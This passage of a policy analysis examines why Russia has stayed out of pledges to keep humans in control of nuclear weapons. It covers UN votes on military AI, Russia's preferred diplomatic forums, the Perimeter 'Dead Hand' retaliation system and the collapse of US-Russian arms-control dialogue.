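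On 21 November 2026 the conference agreed to start developing international rules but left open whether they would be binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). If the conference followed the usual consensus rule, Russia could have blocked this outcome but chose not to.

For topics that the Geneva group does not cover, Russia proposes the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every UN member. Like the Geneva group, the commission works by consensus, and it can only make recommendations. Russia opposes adding AI to the agenda of the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body that has been deadlocked for years, because a new item would make the deadlock worse. It also opposes a new UN working group, partly because of the cost.

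Russia criticises the summits on responsible military AI most harshly. In the working paper, it argues that the organisers want to write standards in a small group and impose them on everyone else as "ready-made solutions". Vorontsov described a similar plan in October 2025, in which governments would reach arrangements "behind closed doors" and ask the rest of the world to approve them.

Part of this complaint is fair, since the organisers of the Seoul summit reportedly did not invite Russia. Other parts are less convincing. Russia attributes the summits to a group of Western states, but South Korea's submission to the United Nations lists Kenya and Singapore as co-hosts in Seoul, along with the Netherlands and Britain. Russia also accuses the organisers of replacing proper discussion at the UN. But according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview by the UN's disarmament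 office, the General Assembly took up military AI only in 2024. The first summit met in The Hague in 2023, so there was no Assembly discussion for it to replace.

None of these Russian texts mentions the US-led political declaration on responsible military use of AI, but Russia's objection to "responsible" standards plainly covers it. Russia also had no part in drafting the declaration.

Russia's preferred forums cannot easily produce a nuclear pledge. The Geneva group works under a treaty on conventional weapons. The Disarmament Commission could in principle discuss nuclear command, but Russia does not seem to want it to. Russia's 2026 working paper refers to about three dozen paragraphs of the UN Secretary-General's report on military AI, but not to the two on weapons of mass destruction. In one of those two, several states stress human control over nuclear weapons. The omission might mean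 nothing, since the paper skips other paragraphs too, but it is consistent with what a Russian delegate said in October 2025 to the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The delegate wanted the nuclear side of AI discussed "primarily among states" with nuclear weapons, and as part of wider talks on strategic stability.

This seems inconsistent with Russia's complaint about narrow circles, since nine nuclear-armed states are a much narrower circle than the roughly 100 countries that went to Seoul. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Russia wants a seat and a veto. It has both in Geneva, in the Disarmament Commission and in any talks among the nuclear powers. It had neither when the three Western governments wrote their 2022 paper, and in the General Assembly it has a seat but can be outvoted.

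### The votes on military AI

| Text and date | For, against, abstaining | Who voted against | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, First Committee, 2024 | 165, 2, 6 | North Korea, Russia | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Military AI, General Assembly, December 2025 | 167, 5, 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Did not oppose or abstain |
| Autonomous weapons, General Assembly, December 2025 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Abstained |
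| AI in nuclear command (resolution 80/23), December 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Abstained |

The 2024 figures come from the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and the 2025 figures come from its *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

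Russia looks most isolated in the 2024 vote, in which even Belarus, its closest ally, only abstained. The Netherlands and South Korea, hosts of the first two summits, had tabled the draft, which referred to "responsible" AI in the military domain. The draft therefore combined the sponsors and the vocabulary that Russia dislikes most, which fits well with the theory that Russia rejects Western initiatives.

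The United States voted for a similar text in 2024 but joined Russia in opposition in 2025, while Russia's own position hardly changed. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported that the United States warned of a path towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI.

Russia has taken part in discussions that followed resolutions it voted against. It voted against the 2024 draft, then submitted the detailed reply that the resolution requested. It also voted against the 2025 text on military AI, which set up informal consultations in Geneva, and then submitted its nine-page working paper to those consultations.

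### Why the vote on nuclear command shows so little

The theory that Russia objects to Western initiatives does not explain its opposition to resolution 80/23, the only one of these texts about nuclear command. Mexico led the work on it. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft of 16 October, lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other sponsors, and Bolivia and Brazil joined later. Kazakhstan is a military ally of Russia. The three Western nuclear powers voted against the text, so Russia can hardly have opposed it as their project.

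A government could also support the joint pledges and still dislike this resolution. In the final text, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. This goes further than the Lima sentence, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and arguably further than the 2022 promise, which covers only "critical" actions. The Assembly also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies ruling out systems that decide on nuclear use autonomously, and devotes a paragraph to the ways AI can fail.

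States did not vote separately on the demand for human control. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists separate votes on only two paragraphs. The paragraph on AI's technical flaws passed 104 to 7 in the Assembly, with 47 abstentions, and the one that put the subject on the agenda for 2026 passed 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The overall tally therefore reflects states' views of the whole resolution, and the nine governments that voted no could all favour human control.

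The stated reasons are more informative than the vote count. Of the nine opponents, only Russia, France, Britain and the United States gave their reasons in committee, with France delivering a joint statement for the three Western powers. According to Mennesson and Harjani's commentary for RSIS, the three could not support the text because it did not reflect the benefits that AI might bring to nuclear command. This objection does not contradict their own pledge on human control.

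Several other governments also had doubts about the text. China abstained for reasons similar to those of the other nuclear powers, according to the same commentary. Pakistan, which also abstained, thought the text left out risks beyond command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states manage those systems. Japan abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities, while Australia made much the same criticism but voted in favour. Switzerland also voted in favour but said the text did not address what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript.

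Russia's reasons were different. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), another automatic transcript, its delegate begins with the preference for talks among nuclear-armed states. The delegate then calls the draft premature, because governments share no understanding of what AI is or what human control is. Without agreed basic terms, "any declarations or commitments in this field" would be speculative and open to varied interpretations. (The English is probably an interpreter's, so the exact words deserve some caution.)

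This comes closer to explaining why Russia stays out of the joint pledges than Vorontsov's complaints about the summits do. The delegate was speaking about a UN resolution, but if nobody knows what "human control" means, a promise to keep it would be worth little even if Russia had drafted it with the United States and China.

As a reason for refusing any pledge, though, the lack of definitions has two weaknesses. First, a promise about nuclear launch doesn't need a definition of AI, and the 2022 sentence doesn't include one. Such a promise does need some idea of what "control" means, but a pledge could avoid even that by stating that only a person may authorise the use of a nuclear weapon. Second, four months after the speech, Russia published its own declaration in this field, the passage on human judgment in its NPT report, without defining the terms.

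India's delegate shared Russia's worry about the "lack of common understanding" of key concepts, and added that AI might improve nuclear command and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. But in the same speech, India stated its position that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, and it abstained. Russia could have done the same, but according to the transcript, its delegate neither affirmed nor rejected the principle.

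The resolution's preamble may also have added to Russia's reluctance, although the Russian delegate did not mention it. In it, the Assembly took note of the American and Chinese statement in Lima and of French and British policy, and urged "other similar explicit declarations". Russia was the only one of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states not mentioned, so by voting yes it would have endorsed a request addressed largely to itself.

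In the same speech, Russia objected on closely related grounds to a proposed UN expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament. It did not want experts to design general tools "in isolation from negotiations on specific agreements", and it warned that work done without Russian experts would carry no weight in any later talks. Russia's resistance to agreeing on general principles in advance therefore extends beyond AI. This resistance is also a mild form of linkage, since a sentence on human control would have to wait for a broader negotiation on strategic stability.

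The 2026 NPT Review Conference does little to clarify Russia's position. Russia's opening statement did not mention AI, and the conference produced no consensus document, so no agreed paragraph shows what wording Russia would accept. Any follow-up to resolution 80/23 at the General Assembly's autumn 2026 session would be a better test, and Russia's explanation of its vote would be more informative than the vote itself.

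### A Russian resolution on civilian AI

Russia has been willing to promote AI principles at the UN when it drafts the text itself. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said the draft was for countries that want to build their digital future without "diktat" from certain states and corporations, and accused Western governments of trying to obstruct it.

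The draft leaves out military uses. This exclusion is quite ordinary and need not mean that Russia is protecting its armed forces from scrutiny. The American-drafted resolution on AI that the Assembly adopted in March 2024 was also limited to civilian uses. Russia has asked all along for military questions to be left to specialised forums.

The voting figures are harder to reconcile with Russia's other arguments. In the working paper of June 2026, Russia argued that discussions of military AI should rest on texts that all states support. It called resolution 79/239 unsuitable because some countries had voted against it or distanced themselves from it. In committee, only North Korea and Russia itself had voted against it. Five months after the working paper, Russia pushed through a text on civilian AI despite 57 objections.

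The Russian draft also says that states should respect and protect human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems, whereas in the working paper Russia calls it "counterproductive" to bring human rights law into the military debate. A state can reasonably want consensus on military AI, which is more sensitive, and accept a majority vote elsewhere. Still, Russia insists on consensus mainly where others might write rules for its armed forces, so consensus is clearly not a general principle of its diplomacy on AI.

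### What China did differently

A government can object to the forums and wording of some pledges and still join others. China, like Russia, has avoided the Western-led texts, and it declined to support resolution 80/23, but it joined the United States in affirming human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

China is less confrontational than Russia on military AI, which may have made it easier for China to make the statement. It did not oppose or abstain on the general resolutions of 2024 and 2025, and it abstained on autonomous weapons where Russia voted no. In its reply to resolution 79/239, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2025) called for AI that remains "secure, reliable, and controllable", whereas Russia dismisses "reliability" as too subjective for this debate. A meeting between the US and Chinese presidents also gave China an occasion to make the statement.

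These differences might explain why China moved first, but not why Russia has not followed by the same route, which avoids nearly everything it complains about. A sentence in a bilateral statement needs no summit, majority vote or Western drafting group, and it would satisfy the demand that nuclear-armed states discuss the matter among themselves.

Russia and China could have pledged together to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, with no Western government involved, but they are not known to have done so. If Western framing were the main obstacle, a joint pledge would have been an easy way around it. Perhaps neither saw any point, since such a pledge is most useful between states that fear each other's missiles. Moscow may feel it has nothing to gain by reassuring Beijing.

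## Do Perimeter and other automated systems make the pledge hard for Russia to give?

Russia has never agreed with the United States or China on even one sentence about human control of nuclear weapons. Its objections to forums and wording don't explain this. A more practical reason may be that the promise would be awkward to keep. Russia still operates Perimeter, the Soviet backup launch system, and a retired general who helped develop it has written that Russia can now retaliate automatically.

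Automated systems such as Perimeter explain Russia's refusal to join the 2022 promise better than its refusal to join the shorter sentence that Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima. Perimeter, even in its original form, is hard to reconcile with the 2022 promise. It conflicts with the Lima sentence only if Russia uses the automatic mode, and even then only on one view of when a president "decides".

### Why the Soviet Union built it

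In the 1970s, Soviet planners worried about a decapitation strike, one that would kill the leaders and destroy the communication links they would need to order a response. Many missiles might survive, but nobody would be left with both the authority and the means to launch them.

The United States had the same worry, and successive presidents dealt with it by giving generals and admirals authority to launch under certain conditions. The Soviet leadership refused to delegate launch authority because doing so was "anathema in a political culture of top-down, centralized control", as the American nuclear analyst Bruce Blair (2014) put it. Instead, it dug deep command bunkers and built equipment that automated part of the retaliation.

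Soviet leaders also had very little time to respond to an attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, explained on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), that the Soviet Union could not count on two different types of sensor to confirm an attack, so its designers didn't assume leaders could decide before the first warheads landed. Podvig drew on Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov said the Soviet Union never relied on launching while enemy missiles were in the air and would order retaliation only after nuclear explosions on its own territory. Podvig sees no reason why the basic principles would have changed, but admits that nobody outside really knows.

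Without a backup system, a leader who receives an alarm that may be false has to launch at once or risk losing the ability to launch. A system like Perimeter lets the leader ready the forces and wait to see whether anything explodes. It may therefore make an accidental war less likely, as long as a false alarm cannot easily satisfy the conditions for a launch.

### How the order would reach the missiles

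Published accounts describe roughly the following sequence.

1. The leadership activates the system. The supreme commander, who is now the president, issues a "preliminary command" that connects the command network and makes a launch physically possible. At about the same time, he authorises the command posts to retaliate on their own if certain conditions hold.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on national territory, using seismic signals and other effects.
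3. Other equipment checks whether the command posts have lost contact with the supreme commander.
4. If there have been explosions and contact is gone, officers in a protected command post decide whether to launch. They have their own authorising codes.
5. Command missiles take off. They carry radio equipment instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes.
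6. Surviving missiles in silos launch automatically, without any action by their crews.

Most of these details come from *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Podvig's book on the Russian arsenal. According to *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026), the command missiles in later versions can also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers. Podvig applies the name Perimeter only to the last two steps, the command missiles and what they transmit, while the popular name "Dead Hand" covers the whole arrangement. Much of the confusion about what is automatic comes from mixing up the two.

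The best physical evidence is a test on 13 November 1984, when American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and with American officials who confirmed important details. The general staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a radio station near Moscow a message that contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allowed the station to operate on its own. The station then sent a launch order to a command missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. That missile relayed the order in flight to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

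This test supports the account of the flight and the broadcast, but it can't show who would make the decision in a war. Blair wrote that the radio station needed only a small team for "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was "totally automated". Such a team would be present at the launch, but it isn't clear that it would decide anything. Some American intelligence analysts thought the system he described was unlikely but possible, according to a New York Times story carried by the Roanoke Times (1993).

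The main evidence that people would decide whether to launch comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the Soviet missile forces who had worked on nuclear command and was Blair's source. According to *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026), Yarynich later clarified that people in a protected command post would make the final decision. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Putin, founded the Dossier Center, one of the groups behind the 2026 investigation of Perimeter. Yarynich also praised the system, telling *Wired* that "the Perimeter system is very, very nice" (Thompson, 2009, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*).

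Accounts differ on whether one person or several would decide, but either arrangement would keep a human in the loop. Khodorkovsky refers to officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, took Thompson's article to mean "a single man inside of a hidden bunker".

These sources are less independent than they look. Blair relied on Yarynich, and the notes to the chapter in Podvig's book state that there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system and cite Blair and Yarynich for much of what follows. Podvig has since added Khromov's recollections and a document from the Soviet archives, both of which fit the earlier account. Still, nearly everything outsiders know about the fourth step came from a small number of former insiders.

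### The automatic version that Soviet leaders did not adopt

Perimeter entered service in January 1985. By then, Soviet officials had considered at least two ways of removing the officers' decision.

The original plan for Perimeter used a timer. The leadership could activate the system in advance, and the command missiles would launch by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set period. Leaders could cancel the launch after a false alarm, but it would go ahead if they had been killed. According to the chapter in Podvig's book, the planners rejected this version because they feared they might be unable to stop the process once it had started. They had good reason to worry, since a broken radio link would also have kept the stop order from arriving.

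The other idea, fully automatic retaliation, appears in a 1985 memorandum from the archives of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's defence industry department, complained in it that the proposal had not received enough attention. As Khodorkovsky describes it, Soviet leaders would have turned on the automatic mode once they expected a nuclear war, and formally told the other side. The notification was essential because an automatic response can only deter an enemy who knows about it.

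Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that the Soviet Union was not running Perimeter automatically when he wrote. It is also evidence that a senior official wanted the system to run that way. A single memorandum can't show what happened afterwards.

Podvig has described the Soviet capability in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'", according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Twenty years later, he wrote that the option of working automatically had "existed back in the 1980s as well", although the Soviet Union had not used it. The first statement may concern only the command missiles and the second the wider command system, or his view may have changed. In both accounts, the Soviet Union did not operate the system without a human decision.

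### The bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen

In late September 2026, the Dossier Center, The Sunday Times and the Danish investigative outlet Danwatch published an investigation of a command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. The Russian military calls the post Object 1335. The reporters worked from more than two million Russian procurement documents that Danwatch had collected from a public database. They also used satellite images, interviews and soldiers' photographs.

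The documents leave little doubt that Russia has rebuilt the site on a huge scale. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) reports that the military bought enough steel for three Eiffel Towers and more than 600 kilometres of electric cable between 2018 and 2024. The Insider, an independent Russian outlet, reports that the papers mention at least 24 underground chambers and that the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. The purchases, which peaked in 2020 and 2021, included earthquake-resistant air conditioning and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination, so the builders evidently expected people to work there during a nuclear war.

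None of this shows how a launch decision would be made, because a bunker would need much the same steel and ventilation whether the officers inside made the decision or watched a machine make it.

The reporters' account of the bunker's purpose relies partly on open publications by Russian officers, two of whom described its link with Perimeter and its upgrade. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote in 2022 that work was under way there to put Perimeter's automation system on experimental combat duty. A colonel named Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trials.

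Khalin is the only source for the automatic mode. He wrote in Veteran Missileman, a military newspaper, that Russia's leaders now had practically reliable means of retaliating "both in automated and in automatic mode", in Podvig's translation. The two adjectives are similar in Russian too, but engineers use them differently. In an automated process, a person still does part of the work, in this case making the final launch decision. In an automatic one, the sequence runs without a new human decision once someone has activated the system and its conditions are met.

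Khalin was well placed to know, since he helped develop Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on a new control component. He probably chose the two words with care. But he described what the equipment can do, not which mode Russia uses or who may select it. He also had a professional interest in presenting the project as a success. No serving official is known to have confirmed his claim, and an exaggeration could help Russia deter a decapitation strike by convincing its enemies that retaliation is automatic.

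Specialists agreed the construction was real but disagreed about what it meant. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation expert at Stanford, told the reporters that "Dead Hand" seemed to be undergoing a large modernisation, which he attributed to Russian concern about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military college, pointed to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, reported both comments the next day.

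Podvig objected to Danwatch's headline claim that Russia had "reactivated" the system, arguing that Russia had never switched it off. The evidence mostly favours him. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia kept the system on alert and spent heavily on modernising it. In 2009 Thompson said it was still in place but "on lower alert", according to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. The Dossier Center itself found a poster with a chronology of the military unit at Object 1335, which lists construction as starting in 1982 and continuing to the present day. Andreyev's date of 2023 probably refers to the upgraded complex.

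Podvig also doubts that Khalin's two modes differ much in a bunker like this one. If the plan is to launch once certain conditions hold, he asks, does it matter whether an officer turns the key after seeing a red light or the signal from the light goes straight to the circuit?

The human decision matters if the officer might refuse. Podvig gives an example from Yarynich's book, in which the missile forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. Khodorkovsky places the incident in the 1970s. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness. The others recognised the command as an error. A machine with the same instructions would presumably have obeyed. But those officers were working in peacetime and could still contact their superiors. An officer deep inside a mountain, with no contact from Moscow and sensors indicating nuclear explosions, would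 have much less reason to suspect a mistake and fewer ways to check. A human decision at that point still has some value, but probably less than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests.

### What Russian figures say about Perimeter in public

Russian commanders have been open about Perimeter's existence for some time. In December 2011, Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the missile forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that the system existed and was on combat duty. He described it much as Podvig does, as a way to get a command to launchers when the usual links had failed.

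Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the missile forces, told the military weekly Zvezda in 2018 that Perimeter worked and that Russia had even improved it. But he warned that few weapons would be left by the time it came into action, because Russia could launch only the missiles that had survived the first strike. This limits how much the system adds to deterrence.

Putin has spoken about the bunkers rather than the launch procedure. In November 2020, he announced a command post built to withstand a nuclear attack, as The Moscow Times (2020) reported. Purchases for Object 1335 were at their peak then, so he may have meant that site.

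Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, has used Perimeter as a threat. On 31 July 2025, during an online quarrel with Donald Trump, he told Trump to remember how dangerous the "dead hand" could be, though he added that no such thing existed in nature. The next day Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia, citing Medvedev's statements. Medvedev was not giving a technical description, and his denial was plainly a joke, but his threat depended on the image of a machine that retaliates by itself. An official promise of human control would weaken that image.

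The state press doesn't seem embarrassed by the word "automatic" either. In its report on the investigation, Rossiyskaya Gazeta called Perimeter a system of automatic nuclear retaliation in its own words. *Insurance against apocalypse*, a December 2026 article in the Belarusian state newspaper SB News, dismissed the Sunday Times story as propaganda but called the existence of Perimeter "a confirmed fact". Newspapers don't set nuclear policy, and they may simply have repeated a popular label. Even so, if Moscow were staying out of the pledges to hide an automatic system, the government's own newspaper would probably be more careful.

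### One accident, two modes

Suppose a crisis has gone on for days. On Monday, the president issues the preliminary command and authorises retaliation. On Wednesday, although no other country has attacked, a Russian warhead explodes by accident near Moscow and cuts off the leadership from the command posts.

In the bunker, the sensors register a nuclear explosion and the equipment registers the loss of contact. In automated mode, this information goes to the officers. They may notice that there has been only one explosion and that the radars have reported no incoming missiles, and decide to wait. In automatic mode, the command missiles take off as soon as the programmed conditions are met. (The real conditions are secret. The designers may also require a missile warning, which would prevent a launch in this case.)

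The table compares the two modes with the 2022 promise, which also covers informing and executing the decision, and with the narrower Lima sentence.

| Step | 2022 promise | Lima sentence, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The president activates the system on Monday | Met in both modes | Met in both modes, if this counts as the decision |
| Sensors report an explosion and lost contact | Automated: met if officers assess the reports. Automatic: broken | Not covered |
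| The launch order goes out | Automated: met. Automatic: broken | Automated: met. Automatic: broken, unless the president already decided on Monday |
| Command missiles broadcast the order | Doubtful in both modes | Not covered |
| Missiles leave their silos without their crews | Doubtful in both modes | Not covered |

The automated mode easily satisfies the Lima sentence because officers decide on Wednesday. They are not the president, but the sentence doesn't specify which human must decide.

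In automatic mode, whether the president decided to use nuclear weapons depends on how we interpret his activation of the system. Russia could argue that he decided to use them under stated conditions and that the machine only detected that those conditions had been met. The Lima sentence leaves this argument open. The argument is more convincing if he activates the system minutes before the launch, after his officers have told him that hundreds of missiles are on their way, because he then knows which attack he is responding to. It is much less convincing if he activated the system two days earlier, when there was no attack.

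In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. A fully automatic mode of Perimeter would break this promise even if a person had switched it on. Suppose an official activates the system on Monday and it sends a launch order on Wednesday. If the activation was the decision to launch, then the order is part of executing that decision, and no person controls it. If the activation was not the decision, then no person decided to launch.

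The last two rows would be a problem for Russia even if Khalin is wrong, because the command missiles were always meant to launch surviving silo missiles without their crews. Russia could reply that the officers' order is the only critical action and that the rest is machinery, like the ignition of a rocket engine. This is a fair reading, since the 2022 paper lets each government decide which actions are critical, but a negotiator might not accept it. During the Cold War, the United States also had missiles that carried radio transmitters to broadcast launch orders, but those orders went to crews, who still had to act on them.

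### Early warning and Poseidon

Podvig thinks the worrying automation comes earlier, when the military assesses early-warning data and the leadership decides on the preliminary command. Both Russia and the United States already automate part of the assessment. According to the chapter in his book, a missile alert in the Russian system might go automatically to the highest levels of command, without prior confirmation, if it contained enough signs of an attack. Duty officers would then judge whether to believe it.

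This arrangement is compatible with the Lima sentence. It probably also satisfies the 2022 promise, as long as the officers' judgment reaches the president before he acts, which it might not with only minutes available. As Podvig points out, an officer who passes on every alert without thinking adds little, so a state could formally keep a promise to involve people at this stage without adding much human judgment. This problem is not specific to Russia, and it did not stop the three Western governments from making the promise.

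The other system that often comes up is Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear warhead thousands of kilometres. Putin presented it publicly in 2018. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green discuss it as a sign of Russian interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. A person can order its launch, as with a ballistic missile, so it is not necessarily automatic in the sense that matters here. Neither weapon can be recalled, but a torpedo may travel for days before it explodes, and radio signals travel poorly through water. A pledge limited to the launch decision would allow Poseidon, while one that required human control until detonation might not. Neither of the existing texts clearly requires control until detonation.

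### Would a pledge cost Russia anything?

Yarynich and Blair, who did the most to make Perimeter public, died in 2012 and 2020, before there was a pledge. No analyst is on record as blaming the system for Russia's absence from the pledge, so anyone making that argument has to build it from more general claims.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that countries are more likely to accept risky automation when they fear losing their ability to strike back. Russia seems to fit, if Lewis and Røseth are right about why it rebuilt the bunker. If retaliation were automatic, an attacker would gain nothing by killing everyone in the chain of command. By publicly promising that a human will always decide, Russia would be telling the attacker that killing the decision-makers could still prevent retaliation, or that one of them might lose his nerve. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin made a related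 case for the United States in War on the Rocks in 2019, proposing an automated response system because new weapons leave presidents so little time.

But humans who survive an attack can provide most of the assurance that a country will retaliate. Britain relies on submarine commanders, each of whom carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Nobody takes Britain's 2022 promise to keep humans in control to mean that it would not retaliate. The original Perimeter design similarly relies on officers inside a mountain. An automatic mode adds only protection against these officers dying, hesitating or disobeying. The Soviet leadership could choose between the officers and an automatic mode in the 1980s, when its fear of an American first strike was acute, and as far as anyone can tell it kept the officers.

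Secrecy also weakens the deterrence argument. Belyakov's proposal involved telling the adversary about automatic retaliation, and Russia has announced nothing of the kind. If Moscow were relying on automatic retaliation to deter Washington, it would probably have said so officially, rather than leaving the disclosure to a retired general writing in a newspaper for missile veterans. Deliberate ambiguity is a more plausible motive. Russia may prefer that American planners can't rule out an automatic response, and a pledge would make that uncertainty harder to maintain. Medvedev's threat is the only evidence for this motive, and it was one remark in a quarrel.

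A pledge might also expose a contradiction between what Russia promises and what it has built, but this risk is small. Neither text provides for inspections, so foreigners would gain no right to see the bunker or its software. Other governments could quote Khalin and accuse Russia of breaking its word, but they could already make that accusation using Russia's report to the 2026 NPT conference, which describes decisive human involvement in its nuclear forces as an "absolute constant". By Andreyev's account, the upgraded site had gone on combat duty about three years before that report came out. If Perimeter made Russia nervous about such statements, it would have had good reason to leave this one out.

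The report's wording is vague enough to be compatible with an automatic mode, since Russia could say that the president's activation of the system was the decisive human involvement. Russia may therefore have been comfortable with its own sentence but unwilling to promise human control over every critical step. That would be a sensible reason to avoid the 2022 promise, but a weak reason to avoid the Lima sentence, which allows the same interpretation.

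Khalin's claim could cause more difficulty for the American side. An American negotiator who has read it may no longer be satisfied with a promise of "human control over the decision", and may ask Russia to agree that a person must give the final order after an attack has begun. Russia could easily accept this if it plans to use only the automated mode. A refusal would be the first real evidence that Perimeter is an obstacle to the pledge.

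## Did the war in Ukraine and the breakdown of arms control keep Russia out?

Meetings with Russian negotiators became rare after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The war may have kept Russia out of the joint pledges by leaving officials few places to draft one. Another explanation, known as linkage, is that Russia had places to talk but refused to take small steps on nuclear risk until the West met its larger demands about NATO, missile defence, and British and French nuclear forces.

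Russia may have stayed out because it lacked a channel for talks, or because it chose to link arms control to the war in Ukraine. People often treat these as one explanation, but the United States would share the blame only for the first, because it broke off the main channel.

The lack of a channel for arms control talks explains Russia's refusal fairly well in 2022 and 2023, but poorly in later years. Russia may also be tying a pledge to its wider conflict with the West. That fits what Russian officials say about risk reduction in general, but Russia has made too many exceptions for this to be a firm rule. No official seems to have said that Russia is withholding a pledge on human control in particular.

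### The dialogue that Washington broke off

Biden and Putin agreed to start a "strategic stability dialogue" at their summit in Geneva on 16 June 2021. Strategic stability roughly means a balance in which neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first. Ryabkov and Wendy Sherman, the US deputy secretary of state, led the delegations. They met in July and September, and at the second meeting set up two working groups, one on the principles of future arms control and one on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". A third meeting, in January 2022, dealt mostly with Russia's demand that NATO stop expanding. Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and Washington broke off the dialogue, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

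It is unclear whether AI in nuclear command ever came up. The second working group's title was broad enough to cover it, but there is no public sign that anyone raised it there. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress, had already recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The commission also wanted American officials to use their existing talks with Russia to discuss AI's effect on crises.

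The Americans had about eight months before the invasion to propose a pledge to Russia in an existing forum. It is unclear whether they did. Russia had not agreed to one by the time the war began, and if the Americans never raised the idea, there were no talks on it for the invasion to end. Either way, an open channel was not enough to produce a pledge.

The P5 did agree on a joint text in this period. Their senior officials met in December 2021 and settled the statement of 3 January 2022 that a nuclear war must never be fought. Thomas Countryman, a former US assistant secretary of state who chairs the Arms Control Association's board, writes in *The Potential of the P5 Process* (2025) that each government insisted on adding wording that diluted the original sentence from the 1980s. In the final text, each of the five also said it intended to maintain and strengthen its national measures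 against "unauthorised or unintended use" of nuclear weapons.

Russia's promise to prevent unauthorised or unintended launches, which China and all three Western nuclear powers also made, is probably the closest it has come to a joint pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. The promise covers future conduct, but it doesn't require a human to make the decision to launch. If a government deliberately built a machine to launch under certain conditions, and the machine did so, the launch would arguably be neither unauthorised nor unintended.

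### The conference of August 2022

Seven months later, when the three Western governments submitted their paper on human control to the NPT Review Conference, Russia and the West could agree on almost nothing. On 26 August, the last day, Russia blocked the final document. In *Russia Concerned About Upcoming NPT Review*, a critical analysis for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, Davis (2026) counts this as part of a Russian record of obstruction.

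Russia said it objected to a few paragraphs that it considered political. The main dispute was over the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which Russian forces had occupied that March. Russia did not single out human control, but when the draft failed, anything it contained on nuclear risk was lost too. The war therefore did prevent a possible joint text here, but only indirectly, through the dispute over the plant.

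The war does not explain every failed conference. The United Nations notes that states also failed to agree on a substantive document in 2015, well before the full-scale invasion. The 2026 conference also ended without one. At a seminar in Moscow afterwards, reported by the PIR Center (2026), Belousov said of this outcome that "we do not view this as a tragedy". He said the main divide was between states that want immediate disarmament and the nuclear-weapon states, which puts Russia on the same side as the United States.

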